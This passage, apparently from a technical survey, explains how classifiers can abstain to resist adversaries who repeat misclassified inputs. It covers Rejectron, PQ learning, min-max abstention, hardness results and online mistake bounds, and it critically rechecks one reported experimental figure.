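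That leaves the rejection rate. Call a training example essential if more rules would be consistent without it. A fresh input from P lies in the disagreement region exactly when it would be essential once we added it, correctly labelled, to the n training examples. All n + 1 draws come from P, so each has the same chance of being essential. Hence

expected rejection rate = (expected number of essential examples among n + 1 draws) / (n + 1).

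For thresholds, only the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest input labelled 1 can be essential. The expected rejection rate is therefore at most 2/(n + 1) for every P, or about 0.2% with 1,000 examples. The cautious rule is the flagging rule from the section on the adversary's knowledge, except that it rejects inputs instead of raising alarms. In the worked example, it rejects every copy of 0.5001.

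So abstention alone is enough for thresholds, although no learner that must always answer can protect them.

Abstaining is also enough for parities. Each parity example is a linear equation, and an essential one doesn't follow from the others. There can be at most k such equations for k bits, so the expected rejection rate is at most k/(n + 1), or 2% for 20 bits and 1,000 examples. This holds for every P, even one under which the learner cannot identify the target. For example, if P always sets the first bit to 0, the learner can't tell from the data whether the target uses that bit. The cautious rule then rejects all strings whose first bit is 1, but this doesn't affect ordinary inputs because P never produces those strings.

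### Singletons: nearly every input is in doubt

Suppose the class is the singletons on a million inputs and P is uniform. With probability 99.9%, a sample of 1,000 examples misses the one input that the target labels 1, so every training label is 0. Any unseen input could be the one labelled 1, so the cautious rule rejects 99.9% of ordinary inputs. Every example is essential, except for occasional repeats. A classifier that always answers 0 would be wrong on one ordinary input in a million.

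Accepting some of the doubtful inputs does no better if the learner must fix h and S before the test inputs arrive. For some target, the rejection rate plus the highest error an adversary can force is on average at least 0.998.

To prove this, choose an input t uniformly at random, and let the target label t as 1 and every other input as 0. Suppose the sample contains only inputs labeled 0. Then t is equally likely to be any of the unseen inputs, of which there are at least 999,000. Let r be the share of unseen inputs that the classifier rejects.

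- If the classifier answers 0 on every unseen input it accepts, it is wrong on t unless it rejects t. The chance of a mistake is 1 − r, and an adversary who repeats t turns that mistake into an error of 100%. The expected error is therefore 1 − r. The rejection rate on ordinary inputs is at least 0.999r, so the two add up to at least 0.999.
- If the classifier accepts some unseen input and answers 1 on it, that answer is wrong unless the input happens to be t. The chance of that is about one in a million, so the adversary can almost always repeat this input instead.

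Multiplying 0.999 by the 99.9% chance of a sample with only 0s gives 0.998. The average over all t is at least this high, so some t must reach it.

The table shows the choices open to a classifier that answers 0 on every unseen input it accepts.

| Unseen inputs rejected | Ordinary inputs rejected | Chance that a mistake is left to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 100% |
| half | 49.95% | 50% |
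| 90% | 89.9% | 10% |
| 99% | 98.9% | 1% |
| all | 99.9% | 0% |

Hiding S from the adversary does not improve these figures, because an adversary who knows only the target can send t every time. Deciding at random whether to reject, separately for each input, does not help either. A classifier that accepts each unseen input half the time rejects about half of the ordinary inputs and is wrong on about half of the copies of t.

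More data helps only when there is enough to identify the target. The cautious rule needs about 4.6 million examples to have a 99% chance of rejecting at most 1% of ordinary inputs. With that many, the learner also has a 99% chance of having seen the input labelled 1, and once it has seen that input, it doesn't need to abstain.

Thresholds and singletons both have VC dimension 1, so the dimension doesn't determine whether abstention is enough.

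### Intervals without a positive example

For intervals, the rejection rate depends on whether the sample contains an input labelled 1. If it does, at most four examples are essential. These are the two outermost examples labelled 1 and the nearest example labelled 0 on each side. The classifier rejects only inputs that fall in the two gaps between the examples labelled 1 and their nearest neighbours labelled 0. If the target interval has probability 1% under P, a sample of 1,000 examples almost certainly contains an input labelled 1, and the expected rejection rate is at most about 0.4%.

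If every training label is 0, a short interval could lie between any two training inputs. The disagreement region then contains everything except the training inputs, so under uniform P the cautious rule rejects 100% of ordinary inputs. Kalai and Kanade point out that abstaining wherever the data don't determine the label can mean abstaining on every test input, even when Q = P.

The proof for singletons also works for intervals. If we divide the line from 0 to 1 into a million equal intervals and choose one at random as the target, a sample of 1,000 examples misses it with probability 99.9%. The classifier must then reject nearly all of the intervals or risk making a mistake in the target. For any number of examples, the adversary can divide the line finely enough to bring the sum of error and rejection as close to 1 as it likes, so no sample size is enough for every interval.

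Samples with only one label occur in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to detect illegal images but has none to train on.

### Putting a price on rejections

Adding errors and rejections together treats a rejection as being as bad as an error. Kalai and Kanade instead use a model, which they attribute to Chow, that assigns a fixed penalty α to each rejection and a penalty of 1 to each error. If α is 0.1, then for singletons on a million inputs the cautious rule has an average penalty of about 0.1 per input, with or without an attack. A classifier that always answers 0 has an average penalty of one millionth without an attack and 1 under attack. The cautious rule therefore has a lower expected penalty only if the probability of an attack is above about 10%.

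A developer who must fix the rule in advance has to guess that probability. Kalai and Kanade avoid the guess by choosing what to reject after seeing the unlabelled test inputs.

### Reliable and useful learning

The cautious rule is much older than the repetition argument. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) wanted a learner to produce a program that answers "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They called the learner reliable if its program never gives a wrong "Yes" or "No". A program that always answers "I don't know" meets this condition, so they also required the learner to be useful, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, its program answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of the inputs from P.

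They did not consider an adversary and assumed that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. But their definition of reliability covers every possible input, so it also rules out any mistake an adversary could repeat.

Their method keeps a list of all candidate rules that fit the data and answers only when every rule on the list agrees. This takes far more data than ordinary learning. With K candidates to start, ln(K/δ)/ε examples are enough to bring the error of every surviving rule below ε with probability 1 − δ. But the surviving rules may be wrong on different inputs, so the learner could have to reject up to a fraction Kε of inputs. To keep the rejection rate below ε by this argument, each surviving rule's error must be below ε/K. With 1,000 candidates, ε = 1% and 99% confidence, this raises the number of examples from about 1,150 to about 1.15 million.

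Rivest and Sloan kept K small by having a teacher break a complicated rule into simple steps and teach one step per lesson. Their example is a simplified version of the American tax rule on who counts as a dependant. One lesson covers "my child or my parent", another "under 19 or in college", and later lessons combine what the learner already knows. Each step joins only two items with "and" or "or", so there are never more than several hundred candidates. But someone must supply correct labels for every intermediate step as well as for the final rule.

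Without such a teacher, the requirement is too strict even for simple classes. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, Kivinen (1990) showed in *Reliable and Useful Learning with Uniform Probability Distributions* that learning rectangles this way takes an exponential number of examples, even if training and test inputs both come from the uniform distribution.

Kalai and Kanade describe rectangles as impossible to learn in these early models, and singletons suggest why. On k-bit strings, a rectangle fixes some of the bits and leaves the others free. A rectangle that fixes all k bits contains a single string, so every singleton is a rectangle. For 20 bits, about 2,700 examples are enough to learn any rectangle to within 1% error with 99% confidence, but reducing rejections to 1% with the same confidence takes at least 4.8 million when the target is a singleton. If the inputs are points in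 a continuous square, thin rectangles cause the same trouble as short intervals, and no finite sample is enough for all of them.

Allowing a few errors instead of demanding none helps only if the learner can also look at the test inputs before it decides what to reject. The proof for singletons allows errors, and it still shows that the sum of errors and rejections is close to 1.

### An experiment with handwritten letters

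In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues tested this in what they called a proof of concept, using the letter-recognition task described earlier. Its adversarial test set contained 24,000 ordinary lower-case letters and 24,000 one-pixel variants of eight misclassified images. A second test set replaced the variants with capital letters, which the training data did not contain.

An experiment compared two ways of abstaining. One was SelectiveNet, a neural network that Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv published in 2019, which uses only the training data to learn which inputs to reject. Its target in the experiment was to answer on 70% of inputs.

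| Test images | SelectiveNet's rejection rate | SelectiveNet's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lower-case letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Half ordinary, half capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Half ordinary, half repeated mistakes | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet handled the capitals well because they look different from anything in its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues say that almost everything it rejected was a capital, but it also rejected 21.08% of the ordinary letters, which means that nearly a quarter of the rejected images were lower-case. SelectiveNet failed on the repeated mistakes because each variant looks like an ordinary letter.

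The other method trained a second classifier to distinguish the training images from the unlabelled test images, and rejected any image that looked too much like a test image. Thousands of near copies of eight pictures are easy to recognize this way. The paper reports the results only as graphs, but with a suitable cut-off the method rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on either test set.

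The figure of 76.78% cannot be right for the test set the paper describes. The graphs count errors as a share of accepted images. If SelectiveNet rejected 24.04% of the images, it accepted 75.96%. The variants made up only 50% of the whole set, so even if SelectiveNet accepted and misclassified all of them, they would be 50/75.96, or about 66%, of the accepted images. Its errors on ordinary letters add almost nothing to that.

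The error was probably even lower. If SelectiveNet rejected ordinary letters at its usual rate of 21.08%, it must have rejected about 27% of the variants, which puts the error among accepted images at about 48%. Counting errors as a share of all images doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because that share could hardly exceed 50%. The test set may have had a different mix of images from the one described, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

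The paper also does not make clear which classifier's mistakes the adversary repeated against SelectiveNet. It shows the eight starting images only for a random forest. At an error rate of 0.02%, SelectiveNet would make about four mistakes on the ordinary images it accepted from the test set, fewer than one for each letter.

These doubts concern the size of the effect more than its direction. Any method that decides in advance which inputs to reject will answer every copy of a mistake it accepts once, and usually near copies too. But the experiment can't show how often a mistake gets past a good rejection rule.

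Montasser's thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), reprints the experiment with the same 76.78% and does not explain the figure. Montasser also worked on the original paper, so this is not an independent replication. The thesis adds a comparison in which classifiers learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits using only 0 to 5 and were then tested on all ten digits. The method that compares training and test images again balanced errors and rejections better than SelectiveNet, this time across ten settings of SelectiveNet's target. The unfamiliar inputs were new digits, like the capitals in the earlier experiment, so the comparison did not test repetition.

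## How does seeing the whole test batch defeat repetition?

For singletons, a rejection rule fixed in advance has to treat the input that the adversary will repeat like a great many harmless ones, because the training data don't distinguish them. A batch of test inputs often does, because the repeated input appears in it thousands of times. Goldwasser and colleagues used this difference to build an algorithm called Rejectron, which limits both errors and unnecessary rejections for every class of finite VC dimension, even against a white-box adversary with unlimited computing power.

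### The order of moves

1. The learner receives n labelled training inputs from P and commits to a consistent rule h in C.
2. Chance draws n natural test inputs from P.
3. The adversary looks at the training data, the natural test inputs, f, h and the learner's algorithm. It then replaces as many of the natural inputs as it likes with anything it likes.
4. The learner sees the resulting batch, without labels, and decides which inputs to reject.

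Rejectron makes no random choices, so the adversary can predict its response to any batch. But the adversary has to submit the batch before Rejectron decides, and every extra copy of a mistake makes the mistake easier to notice.

The error is the share of the batch that the learner accepts and misclassifies. The false rejection rate is the share of the natural inputs from step 2 that the learner's rule rejects, whether or not the adversary left them in the batch.

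### Rejectron step by step

The learner chooses a tolerance ε and starts by accepting everything. It then repeats three steps.

1. Among the rules in C that agree with h on every training input, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs still accepted.
2. If those disagreements make up at most ε of the batch, stop.
3. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h differ, and return to step 1.

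Suppose C is the class of singletons on a million inputs, P is uniform and n = 10,000. With 99% probability, the training data miss the one input t that the target labels 1, so every training label is 0. The learner must return a singleton, so its classifier h labels some unseen input u as 1 and is wrong on both t and u. The adversary replaces 5,000 natural test inputs with copies of t. Let ε be 5.4%, or 541 inputs.

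In the first round, a singleton at any unseen input w agrees with h on all the training data and differs from h only on w and u. For w = t, the two disagree 5,000 times, so Rejectron rejects t and u. No other unseen input is likely to appear more than two or three times, so Rejectron stops in the second round. It has rejected two inputs out of a million, the only two that h got wrong. With the same training data, the cautious rule of the previous section would reject 99% of ordinary inputs.

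Rejectron can reject the adversary's inputs even when none of them repeat. Suppose C is the class of intervals on the line, every training label is again 0, and the target lies in a gap between two neighbouring training inputs. The adversary sends 5,000 different numbers from inside the target. A rule that covers them still agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on 5,000 test inputs, so Rejectron rejects that stretch of the line. In effect, it rejects any region that contains many test inputs and no training inputs, and answers 0 almost everywhere else.

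The learner can use ERM to find c. It builds an artificial data set with n + 1 copies of each training input, with their original labels, and one copy of each accepted test input, labelled with the opposite of h's answer. A mistake on a single training input adds n + 1 errors, more than all the test inputs combined could add, so ERM returns a rule that fits the training data. Among those rules, it picks one that disagrees with h on as many accepted test inputs as possible, because each disagreement matches a flipped label.

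### Why repetition exposes the mistake

Rejectron considers the target f in every round, because f belongs to C and both f and h fit the training data. The accepted test inputs that h misclassifies are exactly those on which f and h disagree. If they make up more than ε of the batch, f exceeds the tolerance and Rejectron can't stop yet. So when it does stop, the accepted inputs that h misclassifies make up at most ε of the batch.

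The algorithm stops after fewer than 1/ε rounds, because each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch. When ε is 5.4%, that means at most 18 rounds.

This argument involves no probability and holds for every training sample and every batch. The learner also doesn't need to identify the target rule, f. Rejectron may reject an input because some other rule disagrees with h even more often, but it can't stop while f disagrees with h too often.

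The adversary can still get some mistakes through. In the singleton example, it could send 541 copies of t, and Rejectron would accept them all. If it sent one more, Rejectron would reject all 542.

### Why Rejectron accepts most ordinary inputs

A learner could keep errors below ε by rejecting everything, so we also need to show that Rejectron rejects few natural test inputs. It rejects none of the training inputs, because every rule c it uses agrees with h on all of them. The natural test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so a rule that rejects no training inputs is unlikely to reject many natural test inputs.

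The proof of the ordinary guarantee randomly splits the 20,000 training and natural test inputs into two halves. If a fixed rejection rule rejects k of these inputs, the chance that all k fall in the test half is at most 2^(−k).

Each possible rejection rule depends on h and at most 18 other rules from C. A class of VC dimension 1 can label 20,000 inputs in about 20,000 ways, so 19 rules can combine in at most about 20,000^19 ways, or roughly 2^271.5. The probability that any combination rejects at least 279 natural test inputs but no training inputs is therefore at most 2^(271.5 − 279), or less than 1%. With 99% confidence, the false rejection rate is at most 2.8%.

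The count covers every rejection rule Rejectron could produce, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing its batch after seeing the natural inputs. For singletons, the adversary can do far less damage than the bound allows. The adversary has to repeat a harmless input about 542 times to get it rejected, so a batch of 10,000 has room for only 18 such inputs out of a million.

### The guarantee

Goldwasser and colleagues state the result as follows. For any target f in C and any P, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training inputs and the natural test inputs, the error and the false rejection rate are both at most

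ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

for every batch the adversary could submit, provided the learner runs Rejectron with tolerance ε*.

For d = 1, n = 10,000 and 99% confidence, the square root is 5.35% and the other term is 0.07%, so each rate is at most about 5.4%. The count above gave 2.8% for false rejections because it used 19 rules, while the theorem uses 2/ε*, or about 37, to keep the formula simple.

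| Training inputs (and test inputs) | Error and false rejections, each at most | General bound on ordinary error, from the first section |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.5% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 5.4% | 0.47% |
| 100,000 | 1.9% | 0.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.65% | 0.006% |

Protection against arbitrary batches therefore takes much more data. Using a hundred times as many examples reduces the ordinary bound by a factor of nearly 80, but the bound for batches by a factor of only about eight.

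The square root comes from balancing the error rate against the false rejection rate. With tolerance ε, the error is at most ε, but the bound on false rejections is roughly 2d · log₂(2n)/(εn), because a lower tolerance allows more rounds. With 10,000 examples and d = 1, a tolerance of 1% gives a false rejection bound of 28.6%, while a tolerance of 20% gives 1.5%. A user who considers errors worse than false rejections can choose a lower tolerance.

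The guarantee also holds if an adversary adds training examples, as long as their labels are correct. Extra examples can only eliminate rules, never the target. The learner must then include more copies of each training input in the artificial data set, so that one training mistake still outweighs the whole batch.

### Inputs that arrive after the batch

Sometimes a learner uses one batch to build a rule for later inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues model this as PQ learning, named after the two distributions. P, Q and f are fixed before any data exist. The learner receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q, and returns a selective classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sum err_Q + rej_P from the previous section must be at most ε.

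Rejectron is a PQ learner for every class of finite VC dimension, although the constants are worse. With 10,000 inputs from each distribution, d = 1 and 99% confidence, the theorem limits the error to 19% and the rejection rate to 9.5%.

A learner can also prepare for several test distributions at once by mixing unlabelled samples from all of them and from P into one batch. If three test distributions and P each supply a quarter of the mixture, an error of 1% on the mixture means an error of at most 4% on any one of the four. Including P keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary inputs too.

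### Rejecting without labels

A variant called URejectron chooses what to reject without using the training labels. It compares any two rules in C, rather than h and one other rule. When it finds two that agree on every training input but disagree on more than ε of the batch, it rejects the inputs on which they differ and searches again. The target and h are such a pair whenever h makes too many mistakes, so the same proof applies, and Goldwasser and colleagues obtain the same bound ε* for both rates.

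Since URejectron ignores labels, a developer can combine it with a separately trained classifier, including one that uses more than two labels. The letter-recognition experiment used a simplified, one-round version. Ignoring labels also means that URejectron may reject inputs whose labels the training data determine. Suppose C is the class of thresholds, and the training data contain 0.2 and 0.3, both labelled 0, with nothing between them. Every threshold that fits these labels gives 0.25 the label 0, so that must be its correct label, and Rejectron would accept a thousand copies of it. URejectron would reject them, because thresholds at 0.24 and 0.26 agree on every training input but disagree on 0.25.

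For simple classes, it doesn't work to train one rule from C to tell test inputs from training inputs and reject whatever it recognizes as a test input. Suppose C consists of thresholds and a cluster of test inputs lies in the middle of the training data. No threshold has the cluster on one side and the training data on the other, but two thresholds, one on each side of the cluster, can isolate it because they disagree only on the inputs between them. Rejectron and URejectron use such disagreements, so they can isolate regions that no single rule in C can describe.

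### No learner can do much better

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes and distributions, no learner can keep errors plus rejections below the order of √(d/n), so the square root in Rejectron's bound is unavoidable in general.

Take n = 10,000 and d = 1. Let P be uniform on 80,000 inputs and Q be uniform on the first 283 of them. Let the target be a singleton, which labels one randomly chosen input among these 283 as 1 and every other input as 0. The learner may know all of this except the target. In 88% of training samples, the input labelled 1 does not appear. About 250 of the 283 inputs are then unseen, and the learner cannot tell them apart.

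If the learner rejects them all, it rejects about 0.31% of ordinary inputs, because each has a probability of 1 in 80,000 under P. If it accepts them and answers 0, it is wrong on one of the 283 inputs, an error of 0.35% under Q. Answering 1 on some of them causes more errors. The sum is therefore at least about 0.28% on average, whatever the learner does. For comparison, a wrong singleton has an ordinary error of only 0.0025% here.

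The number 283 is √(8dn), which makes the two losses about equal. With a smaller range, the learner could reject all the unseen inputs with little loss, and with a larger one, the mistake would be a smaller share of Q. For general d, the target labels d of the √(8dn) inputs as 1, and the sum is at least ½ · √(d/(32n)).

To bring errors plus rejections below ε, the learner needs on the order of d/ε² labelled examples, whereas ordinary learning needs about d/ε. More unlabelled test inputs would not help, because the learner is already given Q.

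The batch has to be large too, and the proof of this shows how an adversary can hide a repeated mistake. Keep P as before, with 10,000 training inputs and 10,000 natural test inputs. If the training data miss t, the adversary picks 100 natural test inputs that also don't appear in the training data. It fills the batch with 99 copies of each of them and 99 copies of t. (That makes 9,999 inputs, and the last one is harmless.)

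The learner now sees 101 unfamiliar inputs, each repeated equally often, and can't tell which is t. If it rejects them all, it rejects 100 of the 10,000 natural inputs, a false rejection rate of 1%. If it accepts them all and answers 0, the 99 copies of t give an error of 0.99%. In 88% of cases t is missing from the training data, so errors plus false rejections average at least 0.87%.

Rejectron's two bounds add up to 10.8% for the same numbers, about twelve times as much. So it may be possible to improve the constants and remove the logarithm, but not to get a bound of lower order than √(d/n).

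### Wrong labels in the training data

Rejectron depends on f being one of the rules that agree with h on the training data. If some training labels are wrong, ERM may return an h that differs from f even on that data. The limit that noise sets on selective classifiers, mentioned earlier, still applies when the classifier sees the whole test batch.

Suppose ten special inputs each have probability 1% under P, and a single easy input has the remaining 90%. The target is a singleton at one of the ten special inputs, but every training label is 0, so 1% of the training labels are wrong. The test inputs are spread evenly over the ten special inputs, with no noise.

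The training data and the batch give no information about which of the ten inputs the target labels 1. If the learner rejects all ten, it rejects 10% of ordinary inputs. If it answers 0 on all ten, its test error is 10%. Any other choice does at least as badly. Errors plus rejections are therefore at least 10%, ten times the share of wrong labels, and no amount of data reduces this.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove the general version. If the learner knows only that the target's error is at most η, it can't guarantee errors plus rejections below √(η/8). For η = 2% this is 5%. (The example above follows their construction for η = 2%, but the general formula loses a factor of two to rounding.)

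The algorithm can cope with some noise if one mistake on the training data no longer disqualifies a rule. The learner gives each training input fewer copies in the artificial data set, so that a rule can make a few mistakes there if it disagrees with h on enough test inputs. With unlimited data, the error is then at most 2√(2η) + 2η and the rejection rate at most 4√(2η), if η limits the target's error in both training and testing. Like the lower bound, these bounds grow roughly with the square root of η, but their constants are large. For η = 0.01%, they are about 2.8% and 5.7%. Once η is above about 1.3%, they add up to more than 100%, which is worse than rejecting every input.

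The kind of noise matters. In the example, the special input has the wrong label every time it appears. Labels might instead be wrong independently, with a probability that may vary between inputs but stays below some limit under a half. The learner can then train a preliminary classifier on a separate, much larger sample, use it to correct the labels of the n training inputs, and run Rejectron on the corrected data. This gives almost the same guarantee as noise-free labels, but the proof requires an extra sample on the order of a trillion examples for n = 10,000, d = 1 and 99% confidence.

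### What the adversary can still do

The theorem limits the share of mistakes in each batch but not the total across batches. A spammer can send 500 copies of one misclassified picture in every batch of 10,000, every day, without exceeding the limit. Larger batches make this harder if the learner also has more training data. With 100,000 training examples and a test batch of 100,000, the theorem allows at most about 1,900 mistakes, while ten separate batches of 10,000 could contain about 5,400 in total.

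If the adversary replaces 30% of the natural inputs, the learner may also reject up to 35.4% of the batch. This may be the right outcome for a website that blocks whatever it rejects, but if people have to check every rejected input, the adversary can create a great deal of work for them. In the lung-scan example, rejecting a cluster of unfamiliar scans would draw attention to the new disease but would not diagnose anyone.

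The guarantee also does not cover a rejection rule that the learner freezes and publishes. Suppose a batch contains 500 copies of t, and Rejectron therefore accepts everything. If the website keeps this rule, the adversary can send only t from then on and force 100% error. PQ learning does not prevent this, because Q would then depend on the data. The learner has to run Rejectron again on each new batch.

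The learner must therefore be able to wait for a batch. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that some applications classify their inputs in batches anyway. When answers have to be immediate, they suggest running the algorithm afterwards, for example once a day, so that a website can remove pictures it has already let through. They also note that a developer may be unable to label some of the test inputs instead. On a messaging platform, for example, the training data might be public messages, while the test data include private ones that nobody is allowed to read.

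### A fixed cost for each rejection

Kalai and Kanade score the submitted batch using the losses from the previous section, 1 for an error and α for a rejection. The loss for a rejection is the same whether or not the input is natural, and the loss for the batch is the average over its inputs.

Their learner also trains h first and then looks at the batch. For every possible choice of what to reject, it calculates the highest loss possible if the target could be any consistent rule in C. It then picks the choice with the lowest worst-case loss. The learner may also reject an input with some probability between 0 and 1. They call the method min-max abstention.

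The calculation uses only things the learner knows, namely the training data, h, the batch and α. The learner can therefore do as well, in the worst case, as if someone had told it which inputs the adversary replaced. Rejecting exactly those inputs is one of its options. That option costs α for each replaced input, and the rest of the batch consists of natural inputs, on which any two consistent rules rarely disagree. The learner's own choice has a worst case at least as low. With probability at least 1 − δ, apart from a small allowance for approximate computation, its loss is therefore at most

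α · (share of the batch replaced) + (2d · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n.

For d = 1, n = 10,000 and 99% confidence, the last term is 0.35%. The loss is then at most 5.35% if α is 0.1 and the adversary replaces half the batch, and at most 0.35% if there is no attack. Rejectron's theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 5.4%, even without an attack.

Min-max abstention also takes into account that some possible mistakes can't occur together. Suppose the adversary fills the batch of 10,000 with 18 harmless inputs, each repeated 555 times. Under the earlier singleton assumptions, Rejectron with a tolerance of 5.4% rejects all 18, one after another. But a singleton gives 1 to only one input, so a learner that accepts them all and answers 0 can be wrong on at most 5.55% of the batch. If α is 0.1, rejecting them all counts as much as being wrong on about 10% of the batch, so min-max abstention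 accepts them. If α were 0.05, rejecting them would count as only about 5%, so min-max abstention would reject them.

This is consistent with the lower bound of order √(d/n) because the two models count rejections differently. In the attack with 101 equally common inputs, rejecting them leads to a high loss in the first model because 100 of them are natural inputs. Kalai and Kanade count rejections in the submitted batch, and their bound rises with the share of the batch that the adversary has replaced. Since that attack replaces about 99% of the batch, their bound on the loss is nearly α.

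Their guarantee is still stronger in one respect. They show how to turn min-max abstention into a PQ learner whose average error plus rejection rate is of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. The learner sets α to about √(d/n) and runs the method on a batch of mostly ordinary inputs, with a small share from Q. A PQ guarantee, in turn, gives only a bound for min-max abstention with √(d/n) in place of the last term above.

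They also give a better bound for a distribution Q that is only moderately more concentrated than P. If P is uniform on the numbers from 0 to 1 and Q is uniform on the lower half, half of Q's probability is in excess of P's. A bound that includes α = 0.1 times that excess would be about 5.3% with 10,000 examples. But Q meets the earlier limit on clustering with L = 2, so the learner can accept everything, and the improved bound is about 0.6%. This bound applies to the average loss, because the number of unpredictable inputs in a batch varies by chance.

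### How much computation it takes

Rejectron runs ERM on data with deliberately flipped labels. Usually no rule in C fits these data perfectly, so Rejectron needs a learner that can handle noise, even if the real data contain none. Kalai and Kanade use the same technique and note that ERM on such data is NP-hard even for disjunctions, which are rules that output 1 if at least one of a chosen set of bits is 1. Their version for linear regression avoids this problem and runs in polynomial time.

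In a separate paper, Kalai and Kanade proved that PQ learning under arbitrary distributions is computationally equivalent to reliable agnostic learning, as Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) recount in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. A reliable learner must almost never output a wrong 1 and must otherwise do about as well as the best rule in C that never outputs a wrong 1. Reliable learning is easier than learning with arbitrary noise, and efficient methods exist for parities. For conjunctions, however, it is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas (several conjunctions joined by "or"), which has been an open problem for decades.

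A testable distribution shift (TDS) learner accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. It must accept if Q = P, and its error must be low whenever it accepts. Klivans and colleagues prove that an efficient TDS learner for arbitrary distributions yields an efficient PQ learner, even though TDS learning appears to require less. When the TDS learner rejects, it has distinguished test data from training data, which gives a weak test for single inputs. Their method uses these tests to divide the inputs into regions. It rejects regions where test inputs greatly outnumber training inputs, and uses the TDS learner's classifiers where that learner accepts. The known obstacles to PQ learning therefore apply to TDS learning, even for linear rules with a margin.

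Assumptions about P can make the problem easier. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a PQ learner for DNF formulas that works when P is uniform and Q is arbitrary. For formulas with s terms on k bits, it runs in time k^(O(log² s)), while the best earlier method had an exponent of about √s.

For linear rules, Klivans and colleagues avoid assumptions about either distribution by letting the learner choose inputs and ask for their labels before it sees the test set. The learner uses the answers to estimate the target's boundary, accepts only inputs far enough from the estimate that it can be sure of their labels, and repeats the process on the remaining training inputs. The resulting PQ learner runs in polynomial time.

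## Does learning the right answer after each mistake help?

Rejectron cannot decide what to reject until it has a whole batch. Many classifiers have to answer each input as it arrives, but some learn the correct answer afterwards. For example, a processor that predicts which way a program will branch sees the true branch a moment later. Learning theorists call this online learning. In each round, the learner receives an input, answers it, sees the correct label and may then change its rule. These corrections stop an adversary from repeating one mistake, but for thresholds on the line it can still cause a new mistake in every round, so the learner also needs to be able to abstain.

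### Remembering each correction

The simplest fix is for the learner to keep a list of the inputs it got wrong, with their correct labels, and check it before answering. In the worked example, the learner then mislabels 0.5001 only the first time, so its error on 1,000 copies falls from 100% to 0.1%.

Bloom filters have a similar weakness and a similar fix. A Bloom filter is a compact summary of a set, such as a list of dangerous web addresses. It recognizes every address on the list, but it also flags a small share of harmless ones, say 1%. An adversary who finds one of these false positives can request it repeatedly, forcing a slow check against the full list each time. An adaptive filter uses the result of that check to correct itself. In one design, the filter stores a short fingerprint of each listed address and flags any address whose fingerprint matches. After a false positive, it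 changes the stored fingerprint so that the harmless address no longer matches. With 10,000 requests, an adversary can get about 9,900 false positives from an ordinary filter but only about 100 from an adaptive one, because the adversary has to find a new false positive each time.

Like a ban on duplicates, a list of corrections fails for a threshold classifier because the adversary can send a different number from the error region in each round. A better learner also uses each correction to eliminate the rules that contradict it. Once it learns that 0.5001 has the label 1, the true cut cannot lie above 0.5001, so every larger number must also have the label 1.

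### How many new mistakes can an adversary force?

Suppose there are 1,024 candidate thresholds, and the learner always chooses the answer that most of the remaining candidates produce. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. Since 1,024 is 2^10, the learner makes at most ten mistakes, however long the game lasts.

The adversary can force all ten mistakes. Each input it sends splits the remaining candidates in half, and the correct label is the opposite of the learner's answer. After ten mistakes, the only candidate left is the target. If the learner's procedure is deterministic and the adversary knows it, the adversary can work through the whole game in advance and fix the target before the game starts. If the learner answers at random, a randomly chosen target still causes five mistakes on average.

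The general version of this number is the Littlestone dimension, which Nick Littlestone introduced in the 1980s. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) defines it with a mistake tree. Each node is an input, with one branch for the label 0 and one for the label 1. C shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some rule in C gives all the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest full tree that C shatters. To force that many mistakes, the adversary starts at the top and always follows the branch that contradicts the learner's answer.

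The learner can also limit its mistakes to that number. For each input, it compares the rules that would remain if the label were 0 with those that would remain if it were 1, and predicts the label whose remaining rules have the larger Littlestone dimension. The two sets cannot both have the same dimension as the current set of rules, because joining their trees under the current input would then produce a deeper tree. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one.

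| Class | VC dimension | Mistakes an adversary can force |
|---|---|---|
| Singletons on 20-bit strings | 1 | 1 |
| 1,024 thresholds | 1 | 10 |
| Parities of 20 bits | 20 | 20 |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1 | no limit |
| Intervals on the real line | 2 | no limit |

Singletons, which were so hard for learners that can abstain, are the easiest class here. The learner answers 0 until a correction reveals the one string labelled 1, and then it knows the target. For thresholds with nine decimal places, a learner can limit itself to 29 mistakes, whereas identifying the cut from random examples took about 7.6 billion examples.

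On the real line, an adversary with unlimited precision can cause a mistake in every round, unlike the smoothed adversaries discussed earlier. Even a learner that answers at random is wrong half the time on average. Goel and colleagues report that an adversary can force mistakes in a fixed share of rounds exactly when the class contains threshold problems of unlimited size. The class of intervals contains them, because intervals that all start at 0 differ only in where they end.

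### Counterexamples drawn at random

How much the learner gains from a correction depends on how the adversary chose the input. Suppose the true cut is 0.5, the learner's cut is 0.50015, and the learner moves its cut to each input it gets wrong. If each input is picked at random from the error region, each correction halves the region on average, and ten corrections shrink it by a factor of about 1,000. But an adversary could send 0.500149, then 0.500148, and so on down to 0.5, causing 150 mistakes. Smaller steps could cause more.

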